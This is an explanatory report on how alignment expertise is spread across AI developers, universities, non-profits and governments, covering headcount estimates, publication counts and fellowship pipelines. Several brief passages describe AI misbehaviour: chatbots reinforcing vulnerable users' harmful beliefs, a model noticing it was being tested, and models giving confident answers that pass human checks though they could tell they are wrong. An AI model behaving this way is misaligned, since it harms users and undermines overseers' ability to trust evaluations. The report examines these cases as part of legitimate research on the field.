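# The concentration of AI alignment expertise in a few developers

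## What alignment expertise is and why it matters who has it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals, and respect the limits, that its developers intend. It is needed because developers train a modern AI model on text, examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the resulting behaviour can differ from what they meant to teach. Few people have long experience of correcting such differences in the most capable systems, and many of them work for a handful of companies. Other companies train systems of comparable power with less care. They may lack specialists, in which case more specialists could help, or they may lack computing power, methods that work, or any strong wish to spend money on alignment. A government or funder that misjudges the cause will pay for the wrong remedy.

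### Alignment and the rest of AI safety

Alignment is one part of AI safety, which also covers protection against misuse, model security, capability testing and policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and notes that current work leans towards behaviour. The statement had more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society.

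A scheme from Google DeepMind is more useful for telling cases apart. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) classify risks by which party, if any, intends harm. In misuse, the user instructs the system to do harm that the developer does not want. In misalignment, the system itself causes harm that, in some sense, it knows the developer did not intend. They use "knows" broadly enough to cover even a bias instilled by training. In a mistake, the system lacks the information to foresee the harm. For example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. They set aside a fourth group, structural risks, which arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates misalignment from "pure malfunction" in much the same way.

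In 2025, Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability), disclosed a misuse failure in which outsiders had used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. An example of an alignment failure is chatbots reinforcing the harmful beliefs and plans of psychologically vulnerable users, in incidents that, according to Bengio and colleagues, include suicides. This happened without an attacker, and the developers did not want it. Insofar as training had taught the model to agree with users, this is misalignment in DeepMind's broad sense; where the model merely misread the user's state, "mistake" would be the better word. Shah and colleagues describe a more troubling form of misalignment, in which a system gives confident answers that pass human checking even though it has what it needs to tell that they are wrong.

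A security failure can happen without any bad behaviour by the model. If an intruder copies a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, from the developer's servers, the developer no longer decides who runs or retrains the model. This is true even if the model is perfectly aligned and nobody has yet done any harm with it.

These distinctions matter because progress on one problem can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think approaches without this side effect are possible in principle. The intuition is that a system that faithfully does what people want will also help people who want to cause serious harm.

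The obstacle can also differ from one problem to the next. For sexual abuse imagery, Bengio and colleagues judge that the science is comparatively mature and that progress is limited by a lack of standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. They may well be right about abuse imagery, but we cannot infer from this what holds back alignment.

The labels also overlap in practice. *Positive Alignment* (2026), for instance, classifies both controllability and "harm avoidance", which includes keeping models from producing hazardous outputs, as alignment. A company using that definition will report more alignment staff than one that counts only people working on whether the system does what its developers intend.

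### What alignment researchers do

Much of the hands-on work falls in post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned from bulk text and that shapes how it behaves. (Some writers use the word more widely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also count methods that let a model spend more computing power on an answer.) Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out the sequence of steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT:

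1. Staff collect prompts of the sort that users send, and people write good answers to them.
2. The developer trains the model to imitate those answers.
3. People compare several of the model's outputs and mark which they prefer.
4. Those comparisons train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs the way people would.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the main model towards outputs that score well.
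6. Human evaluators check what came out.

Each step usually takes some iteration and debugging. The whole sequence took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time of the essay, Leike thought it would take about three, because data and code could be reused. He also warned that the saving was partly illusory because the same techniques stop working at some point on more capable models, since people cannot reward good answers to questions that are too hard for them to judge.

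Much alignment research addresses that problem. In one response, which Shah and colleagues call "amplified oversight", AI systems help people judge work that they could not judge unaided. Researchers then have to decide which tasks need such oversight for the model to behave well on the rest. Some researchers study a model's internal workings (interpretability) to find out why it behaves as it does. Others assume that training may have failed, so they monitor the model and restrict its access as they would for an untrusted insider. This approach, called AI control, is on the border of alignment, so a count of alignment researchers could reasonably include or exclude the people who work on it.

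Alignment researchers work on changing what a model is disposed to do, which evaluators, security engineers and policy staff don't have to do. Evaluators measure models. A typical task is to build exercises that test whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, run the model through them and report the score. Security engineers protect the weights from theft, for example by reducing the number of people who can access them alone. Policy staff work on the rules and standards that developers should follow.

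Alignment overlaps with neighbouring fields, however. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model often said it was being tested. According to Bengio and colleagues, Apollo concluded that its results could not be reliable evidence of alignment. Designing a test that would provide such evidence is as much alignment research as evaluation. Shah and colleagues list training a model to decline harmful requests as a defence against misuse, but it is also post-training, and someone who has done it for years has presumably learned things that apply to alignment. Not all post-training is alignment, since developers also use it to make models better at mathematics and coding. Job titles are therefore only a rough guide to who has the expertise.

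### The alignment tax and the careless competitor

An alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to have an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion forum where much of the early debate took place, describes the two extremes. Nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if there is no tax. At the maximum tax, an aligned system is useless, so the only choices are to deploy an unaligned system or none.

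*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea of an alignment tax to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the term's popularity to Paul Christiano, both alignment researchers. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) compared two imaginary projects, one that hurries where it can but takes enough care to have better than a 25% chance of an aligned system, and one that cuts every corner. He proposed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He argued that it would have to build extra components, test for longer, get more people to approve each change, and forgo quick fixes that the other project could use. He based this estimate on analogies with projects such as space probes and secure operating systems, and had no measurements of AI projects to support it.

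The talk *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) divides the problem of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects on the world. The alignment tax applies only to the first. Companies and governments can become willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it until accepting it is easy. Leike later divided the tax into lost performance, development cost and delay before release. He counted researcher time as a development cost, along with computing power and payment for human feedback. He roughly guessed that the total development cost of InstructGPT, an early aligned model from OpenAI, was between 5 and 20% of GPT-3's. Customers mostly preferred InstructGPT to the raw model, so part of the tax was negative in that case.

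*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes the situation that makes the alignment tax strategically important. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared AI developers, some cautious and some incautious, to people crossing a minefield in which a single mine could kill everybody. A cautious developer that moves too fast may cause the catastrophe itself, but if it moves too slowly, a less careful one may get there first. Even if the cautious developer succeeds, others can still build equally powerful systems without the precautions. Karnofsky thought the position would be alarming even if alignment took only about 10% more effort, because so many developers might skip that effort. He added that making a system safe enough to sell could take much less work, and a different kind of work, than making it robustly safe. InstructGPT's popularity is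 evidence only about making a system safe enough to sell.

His essay also imagined two companies that would both love to slow down and race only because they fear each other. By 2025 Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, and Wiblin, who interviewed him that July, reports that he strongly rejected this as a general picture of the industry. If he is right, some developers are racing because they want to. (He was by then an employee of one of the racers.)

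None of these early statements includes the claim that careless developers have too few people with alignment expertise. Yudkowsky assumed that the two projects he compared had the same ideas and similar computing resources, and asked only about time. Christiano asked how much developers would have to give up for alignment and whether they would be willing to do so. Karnofsky recommended that careful developers share safety techniques widely, which helps careless developers only if they can put a published technique to use. The claim about expertise starts from doubt that they can, because a published technique may be worth little without someone who has made it work before.

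The concern about who has alignment expertise also assumes that a careful developer with the right staff can align its systems. Nobody has shown this for systems much more capable than their overseers. Shah and colleagues call their own approach exploratory, and Bengio and colleagues say that present science does not adequately cover some severe risks. If the assumption is false, spreading experts across more developers would not enable those developers to align such systems, because the necessary skill does not yet exist.

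### Who counts as a laggard

A laggard is a developer of highly capable models that is well behind the most careful developers in alignment, whether or not it is behind in capability. For example, a company that trains one of the strongest models in the world but puts little effort into aligning it is a laggard, while a small company that is a year behind the frontier but aligns its weaker models thoroughly is not.

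Capability lag matters because it gives careful developers time between encountering a dangerous capability themselves and seeing it in less careful hands. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If all the laggards were that far behind, careful developers would have roughly that long. But the estimate measures the models' capabilities, not how well anyone has aligned them. Releasing weights also does not make a developer a laggard, although it lets strangers undo the developer's alignment work.

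There is no comparable figure in months for alignment lag. Benchmarks rank capability fairly well, but a model that behaves well in tests may do so because it has recognised that it is being tested. Apollo had this problem with Claude. Judging who is behind therefore depends a good deal on what developers do: the staff they assign, the tests they run before release, and what they change when a test goes badly.

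### Four things a laggard might lack

There are four main candidates for the binding constraint, roughly the one input of which more would help most.

- People who know how to do the work may be too few, or may all be employed elsewhere. Policy should then pay for training and make it easier for experienced researchers to move to, or advise, the companies that lack them.
- Alignment experiments need computing power, and a laggard may have none to spare after training and serving its models. In that case subsidised or reserved computing time for alignment would do more than another fellowship programme.
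- The techniques may not be good enough, at least in the form in which outsiders can get them. Money should then go into research, and into persuading the leading developers to publish what works.
- Willingness is how far a developer's leaders choose to spend people, compute and time on alignment. Where that is the thing missing, regulation, liability and pressure from customers would matter more than any addition to the supply of the other three.

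The candidate explanations are not independent. A company whose leaders do not care about alignment will hire few people to work on it, so we would expect a small alignment team under both the first explanation and the last.

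## How many people work on alignment and where they are employed

The leading AI developers do not publish how many people they employ on alignment, so every figure is an outsider's estimate. The two estimates that bear directly on concentration differ widely. In one, which covers all the AI safety organisations its compiler could find, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ about a seventh of the technical staff. The other covers only those three companies and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but its total is more than four times the first estimate's figure for the three. Both are counts of AI safety staff, a wider group than alignment researchers.

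### McAleese's counts

Stephen McAleese first estimated the size of the field in 2022 and repeated the estimate with more data in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). He counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so several part-time workers whose hours add up to one full-time job count as one FTE.

He searched for organisations that work on AI safety and listed those doing technical research separately from those doing governance, policy or advocacy. For each organisation, he checked the team page, LinkedIn and its people's publications, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at its number of full-time equivalent staff. For the big companies, he relied partly on research agendas and papers, and included only teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability. To estimate staff numbers in earlier years, he assumed that every organisation had employed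 its present number of staff since the year it was founded. He then added up the staff for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve to the totals.

The 2022 count was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs), and the 2025 count was about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The technical list contains 67 active organisations with a total of 604 FTEs, and more than half have five FTEs or fewer.

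An exponential curve fitted the technical totals best, with staff growing by 21% a year and the number of organisations by 24%. At 21% a year, the field doubles in a little over three and a half years. The true rate is probably higher, because the model treats each organisation as having had the same number of staff since it was founded, which inflates the early totals. Google DeepMind, for instance, has 30 FTEs in the dataset and was founded in 2010, so it is counted as having had 30 safety researchers that year. The model gives about 50 researchers worldwide in 2015, but one reader who was around then thought there were at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. The headline totals rose from 300 to 600 in three years, or 26% a year, although some of that increase comes from organisations that the first count had missed.

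Another reader estimated that research on AI capabilities is growing by 30 to 40% a year. If that is right, alignment researchers are becoming a smaller share of AI researchers even as their number rises.

There does not seem to be a recount for 2026. If the 604 grew by 21% in a year, the total would be about 730 in the autumn of 2026. This may be low, because LinkedIn said in October 2026 that hiring demand for AI safety jobs had risen 91% in a year, according to Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, a South Korean news report. But LinkedIn's category includes policy and product work as well as technical research, and job openings don't measure how many researchers are employed.

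### Objections from readers

Several people who commented on the count work in the field, some of them at organisations on the list. The most important objection was that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The count would miss a professor in an ordinary computer science department who spends all her time on alignment. McAleese accepted this and added that it would also miss someone who divides their time between safety and other research on language models.

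Publication figures suggest that there are many such people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the papers accepted at a set of machine learning and AI ethics conferences, and found that AI safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. If the 604 FTEs had written all of the 2025 papers without collaborating with each other, they would have averaged more than two each. The number of papers also rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025, and no estimate shows staff growing nearly that fast. Some of the increase must come from researchers who took up safety topics, or started to describe their work as safety, without changing jobs.

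Readers also corrected particular entries. The table gives 10 FTEs to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, but a member of the centre put the figure at about 18. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 in the table. Other errors made the count too high. McAleese had entered Apart Research, a non-profit, twice, and he removed the duplicate. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which is on the non-technical list, said perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs worked on the governance of very advanced AI.

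One reader calculated that McAleese's current count of researchers was probably an undercount of 50 to 100%. The reader noted that McAleese's figures for past years had risen between the first count and the second. The figure for 2016 went from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. If each new count adds people who had already been working in the field for years, the current count must be missing people too.

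The argument is good, but the 2016 figures are poor evidence for it. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily to its size at the time of the count. In 2025 he assumed that each had its full present size from the start, which raises the totals for early years even if no missing researchers were found. His table allows a better check. The organisations in it that existed in 2022 have 386 FTEs, about 29% more than the 300 or so he counted at the time, though some of the increase is staff hired after 2022. The corrections for CHAI (80%) and Google DeepMind (at least a third) are larger, but people are more likely to write in about a number that is wrong, so these two may not be typical. It seems plausible that the true total is around 50% above his count, mostly because of the universities. It could also be double his count, but the revisions so far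 do not establish that.

### Olson's count of four companies

Olson (2026) asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to count the people working on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, after the companies declined to give staff numbers. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, a little over 3% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Olson reported the figures in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column of 18 March, which also appeared in full in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*.

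The count of 373 uses a broad definition that covers people who align models with human values, keep the systems secure or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, Glass.ai also included some people with uninformative titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Bug bounty participants do not seem to be full-time staff. But Glass.ai could not find employees whose public profiles give no hint of safety work, and Olson acknowledges that the count probably misses some people at each company.

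OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figures were too low but again declined to supply better ones. xAI did not reply. Anthropic gave the most specific objection, saying that Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff there "materially understates" the number of people whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. A company has an interest in saying this, but it is partly true of alignment, because an engineer who works on post-training may be making a model both better behaved and more capable.

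The column gives no separate figures for the other three companies, which must have 254 people between them. Most are presumably at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades nine developers, found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI.

### How much the share depends on the definition

McAleese gives Anthropic 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Together they have 85 of the 604 technical FTEs, or 14%. Replacing those 85 with Olson's 373 raises the total to 892 and the companies' share to 42%.

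The two counts measure different things. McAleese looked for teams doing technical safety research full time, whereas Glass.ai looked for anyone whose work might make AI safe for people to use. At Anthropic, McAleese counted 40 people and Glass.ai counted 119, about six months apart. The company was growing quickly, but it is unlikely to have tripled its safety research staff in that time, so most of the gap must come from the definitions.

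The 42% is also biased upward, because it counts people at the companies under a wide definition and everyone else under a narrow one. The wide definition Glass.ai used for the four companies would find more people at universities and non-profits too. We can allow for this by raising the figure for the rest of the field by the 50 to 100% that McAleese's reader proposed.

| Figure used for the leading companies | Figure used for everyone else | Companies' share |
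|---|---|---|
| McAleese: 85 | McAleese, doubled: 1,038 | 8% |
| McAleese: 85 | McAleese: 519 | 14% |
| Olson: 373 | McAleese, doubled: 1,038 | 26% |
| Olson: 373 | McAleese, plus half: 779 | 32% |
| Olson: 373 | McAleese: 519 | 42% |

The 8% is probably too low because it corrects the count for everyone except the companies, where readers thought McAleese had also missed people. The 42% is probably too high for the opposite reason. The true share seems most likely to be between 15 and 35%. A quarter of the staff at three or four employers would be a high concentration compared with most research fields, but the large majority would still work elsewhere.

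### Staff by type of employer

McAleese's table lists organisations by research topic. The breakdown below roughly sorts the 67 active ones by type of employer instead, though a few are hard to place.

| Type of employer | Technical FTEs, 2025 | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI developers | 90 | 15% | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5 |
| Other companies | 73 | 12% | Goodfire 29, Conjecture 10 |
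| Non-profits and independent researchers | 259 | 43% | METR 31, Apart Research 30, MATS 20 |
| Universities | 131 | 22% | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute 50 |

On this count, non-profits employ the most technical safety staff, almost three times as many as the large developers, but many of these staff do not do alignment research. MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI account for 48 FTEs. MATS trains new researchers, and the other two largely provide workspace and programmes for other people's research. METR and Apollo Research, with another 50 FTEs between them, test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

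We can make a rough estimate for alignment alone by removing the entries that McAleese labels as evaluation, AI security or forecasting, a two-person group that studies how bad institutions might become permanent, and the three programmes just mentioned. About 430 of the 604 FTEs remain, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have 20% of them, compared with 14% of the full count. The labels are crude because McAleese gives each organisation only one. All 40 people at Anthropic, for example, appear under interpretability, although the company does a good deal of other alignment research. The three companies' share is still probably higher for alignment alone, because a larger part of the safety work outside them consists of testing, training and support.

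OpenAI's 15 looks low for a company of its size. Departures may partly explain it. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. McAleese's method may also contribute, since some people who work on safety at OpenAI are not on a team with a published research agenda. OpenAI told Olson that it had large and growing teams working on safety.

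The most serious gap in the data on laggards is that the table has no entry for xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. These developers are the most likely to lack alignment specialists, but there is no usable count for them. A missing entry does not necessarily mean that a developer has no alignment staff. The Future of Life Institute describes a two-layered arrangement at Alibaba Cloud, with one team working on its Qwen models and another responsible for security, and credits Z.ai with some safety research built into its products, but it gives no staff numbers for either company.

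The university figures are also weak. The 131 FTEs belong to 16 groups, most of them named after a single professor, so the entries can become outdated when professors move. The table lists David Krueger's group at Cambridge, but the Future of Life Institute, which has him on its review panel, lists him at the University of Montreal.

### Governments and China

The UK AI Security Institute is the largest entry in McAleese's technical list, ahead of Anthropic. He gives it 50 technical FTEs and another 25 in governance. He gives 50 FTEs to the European AI Office, which helps carry out the European Union's AI law, and 10 to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), all on his non-technical list. These are guesses from 2025, made in the same way as his other figures, and no later figures of the same kind seem to exist.

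The totals overstate how much alignment expertise governments have. McAleese labels the British institute's technical work as evaluation, and the only other government entry on the technical list is one full-time equivalent at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Officials who enforce regulations or write testing standards do not normally train models.

The technical list has one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, which would be under 2% of the world's technical safety researchers. Four Chinese organisations on the non-technical list have another 35 FTEs: the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, the China AI Safety and Development Association, Concordia AI, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Most of the other organisations on both lists are American or British.

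The Chinese figure is almost certainly far too low. One reader said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "safety" in their names, and gave a Beijing laboratory as an example. This appears to be the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, whose director, Yi Zeng, also sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel. China has no general shortage of AI researchers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, finds that the United States and China are extending their lead in producing and attracting top AI researchers. That study covers AI as a whole, so it shows only that China has many people who could learn alignment work. The number who already do it is unknown, and an English-speaking compiler who searches for organisations that call themselves AI safety groups would have trouble finding them.

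### Who publishes safety research

Publication counts are another measure of where the expertise is, and they don't rely on estimates of team size. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, of which 795 came from the universities and 383 from the companies.

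A paper can have authors from several institutions, so the study also divided the credit for each paper among them. A paper with four authors, two of whom work at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, universities have 438 papers and companies have 255, which raises the companies' share from 33% to 37%.

The sample includes nearly all the Western companies that matter but only six universities, and no non-profits, government institutes or Chinese organisations. A wider sample would give the companies a smaller share. However, "safety and reliability" includes subjects such as bias in deployed products, which the companies have mostly left to academics. The study finds that corporate research is increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, so the companies' share of alignment research alone is probably higher than 37% in this sample.

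The papers also give a rough idea of how many academics the staff counts miss. McAleese lists about 71 FTEs at the six universities and 90 at the five companies, with none for Microsoft. Yet the universities produced about 70% more papers than the companies, after credit for joint papers is divided. Part of the difference arises because academics have more reason to publish and companies keep some of their findings private. The rest is probably due to university researchers whom McAleese's method could not detect.

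Citations are much more concentrated in a few companies than papers are. Strauss and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, not just safety, the companies' papers average about 78 citations each and the universities' about 22. Citations show whose work other people read and build on, but they don't measure quality, because researchers also cite a company's paper when it describes a widely used model or when the company is famous.

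A third analysis, Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, estimated how the share of each company's output devoted to safety had changed over time. Finke collected the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. He used a language model to classify each work, from its title alone, as safety, capabilities or something else. The estimated safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rested mostly on its output around 2023.

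His readers gave good reasons to doubt this. Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not searched, and he said he would need to redo the analysis. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on the natural sciences, which lowers its safety share but has no bearing on how it treats its language models. The most serious objection was that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so the published total leaves out much of the work that safety research should be compared with. Finke also warned that a blog post is not equivalent to a research paper, and that the uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. His figures are not reliable enough to rank the companies, and they don't measure how many alignment researchers each one has.

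Counts of publications, like counts of staff, depend on where a study draws the boundary of the field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected AI safety papers using a list of 35 laboratories together with individual researchers. The list includes small specialists such as Redwood Research, but also Google Research and Meta, which mostly do other work, as well as the Forecasting Research Institute and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Counting staff from that list would give yet another total and another share for the companies.

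### The size of the field and what is concentrated in it

A reasonable range for technical AI safety in late 2026 is 700 to 1,700 FTEs. The lower end adds one year's growth to McAleese's 604. The upper end uses Olson's figure for the companies, doubles McAleese's figure for everyone else and adds the same growth. If about 70% of these people work on alignment, as in McAleese's table, there are between 500 and 1,200 alignment researchers. That proportion is uncertain, particularly for the companies, where Glass.ai's definition included security staff and others who do not work on alignment. Judging by the conference papers, considerably more people must contribute part of their time, but nobody has counted them.

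Alignment headcount is only moderately concentrated. A lagging developer that only needed people who had published on alignment would find most of them outside the leading companies.

Seniority is harder to judge, because none of these counts shows how long anyone has worked in the field or on what. The evidence is mostly individual cases. *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* (The Decoder) reports that Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, went to Anthropic's alignment team to work under Jan Leike, who had also come from OpenAI. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) describes a move in the opposite direction. Journalists report on well-known people at well-known companies, so such cases would make senior staff seem to move among a few employers even if most did not. Universities and non-profits also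 employ people who have worked on alignment for a decade or more.

Only the staff of a frontier developer, and perhaps a few close partners, can take part in the post-training of its newest model and see what goes wrong. Others can practise on open-weight models, which are somewhat weaker. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) claims that few organisations outside a handful of frontier laboratories and academic groups can do difficult alignment work "at production speed". The paper gives this as the reason for its study of consulting firms but does not test it. The claim is plausible for production work, where speed depends on computing power and engineering support as well as skill.

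The evidence of concentration is strongest for influence. The three leading companies have the most cited safety research, and their employees decide how the most capable models behave. Much of this influence can belong to a few people. According to Olson's column in Mint, one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, an 84-page document on how the model should act. Olson mentioned this as a sign of how little the company spends on such work. It is also a reason not to rely much on headcounts, since losing that author could matter more to Anthropic than losing ten of the other 118 safety staff Glass.ai found there.

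## How alignment researchers are trained and why experienced ones are scarce

The usual way into alignment research is a fellowship of about three months, in which a working researcher guides a newcomer through a project. Far more people now finish these fellowships each year than the field can employ. Employers still report a shortage of researchers because they mostly want people who can choose a research question and pursue it without much help, and a few months of training is rarely enough to learn to do that.

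### From first course to first job

People entering the field often start with a part-time online course, which is generally the easiest step. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends BlueDot's courses, along with writing and side projects that show what the applicant can do.

The fellowship is much harder to get. According to a review of the field's hiring posts that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2026, many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, though this figure came from the reviewer's own then-unpublished research. Applicants usually try several programmes, so the share who get in somewhere is higher. Someone who applied to five, each with a 3% acceptance rate, would have about a 14% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent, but they aren't, because the programmes look for similar things.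 *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) points out that programmes run once or twice a year and accept applications for only a short time, so a rejected applicant may have to wait months for another chance.

Applicants to AI safety fellowships are often well qualified. For example, yeedrag, who wrote *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), had already been first author of a conference paper and spent a summer internship on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

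MATS, which runs fellowships in Berkeley and London, has published its selection process for summer 2026. About 2,200 people applied. MATS used a language model to remove those who clearly fell short, then used further automated scoring to pick about 600 for the last stage, where mentors ranked the applicants to their own projects. It then made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants.

For experimental research, MATS based half of an applicant's score on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. It reduced the research score by 40% if the applicant's experience was distant from the projects they had chosen, so an otherwise perfect applicant from a distant field could score at most 80 out of 100. This is a reasonable way to find people who will be productive within 12 weeks, but it puts experienced outsiders at a disadvantage.

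Fellows at MATS receive a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing power, housing and a research manager. MATS says about 75% continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes a similar programme, in which most fellows write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages and about 70% continue for up to six more months.

| Step | Typical length | Selection |
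|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | Weeks, part time | Usually light |
| Fellowship and mentored project | 9 to 12 weeks | About 5% of applicants at MATS, under 3% at many programmes |
| Funded extension | Up to 6 months at Pivotal, 6 to 12 at MATS | 70 to 75% of fellows continue |
| First research job | Hiring alone can take months | No reliable rate |
| Independent researcher, then mentor | Probably several years | No reliable rate |

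Most of the competition is therefore for fellowship places and then for jobs afterwards. The spring 2026 review projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships during the year, more than the estimated 700 to 1,700 full-time equivalents in the whole technical AI safety workforce. At the 21% annual growth that McAleese measured, the field would add only about 150 to 350 technical posts a year. Some fellows complete two programmes, some return to their studies, and some will replace people who leave, but there are not enough jobs for all of them.

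### What becomes of the fellows

MATS has the best record of any programme that publishes one. It trained 446 fellows over four years, and it reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded organisations in the field. The spring review gives the 80% figure for people who took part before 2025, a fairer group to measure because recent fellows may still be on extensions.

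Alumni who stay in the field are easier to trace and more willing to answer surveys than those who leave. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered a voluntary survey, and MATS warns that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful people. If 95% of those 123 worked in the field but only half of the other fellows did, the share for all 446 would be about 62%. The 95% and 50% are assumptions, and MATS may have traced alumni in other ways to reach its 80%, but a voluntary survey alone could easily be wrong by that much.

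The survey leaves unclear how many alumni the leading companies employ. Its table puts 50 to 100% of each cohort at a frontier laboratory and 83 to 100% at an AI safety organisation, so the categories must overlap. But the accompanying text puts the share at safety organisations at 50 to 80% or more. Some cohorts also have fewer than ten respondents.

The most common answer about what helped was improved research or technical skill, named by 32 respondents. But 30 named a stronger CV, 24 named professional connections and 21 named a reference from their mentor. Fellows seem to gain a good deal from having someone known in the field vouch for them, which makes sense given how employers choose.

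### Why employers reject juniors and still need researchers

At the end of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, mostly about technical work. He found that the main obstacle to growth at technical organisations was a lack of senior people to supervise junior ones. A junior researcher can often run an experiment but needs help deciding whether it is worth running. Each senior researcher can give that help to only a few people before its quality suffers. Employers therefore look for applicants who need little supervision. Most of those applicants are already experienced, so the juniors who are turned away have nowhere to get experience.

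Employers had the most difficulty finding people with "research taste", the ability to see which directions are promising, keep a project to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. Because it is difficult to judge from a CV or an interview, employers rely on having worked with the applicant or on a recommendation from someone they trust. Academic references count for little because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even warm references from yeedrag's two referees, a professor and a manager at an insurance company, would have been less useful than one from a mentor the employer already knew.

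A three-month fellowship may not be enough, even with such a mentor. Some employers told Teichman that they wanted longer trials because they couldn't tell after three months whether a fellow was independent or merely worked well under close supervision. Others wanted trials of only four weeks so that they could test four or five times as many people. With shorter trials, employers would find more people who are already good, but the trials would do less to train anyone.

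Fellowships are poor preparation for building safety methods into products. At frontier companies, some staff invent and test these methods, while others add them to products without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. The second job requires senior software engineering skills, and the companies fill it largely from their existing engineers. A lagging company that hired ten good fellows would get people suited to research, but perhaps nobody ready for this engineering work.

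MATS trains researchers and relies on donations, so it stands to gain from a shortage of researchers. It also chose which organisations to interview, and it presents the results as impressions rather than measurements. Not all the interviews support its case, however. Some large organisations had the capacity to take on more people but were held back by internal limits on headcount, not by a lack of supervision.

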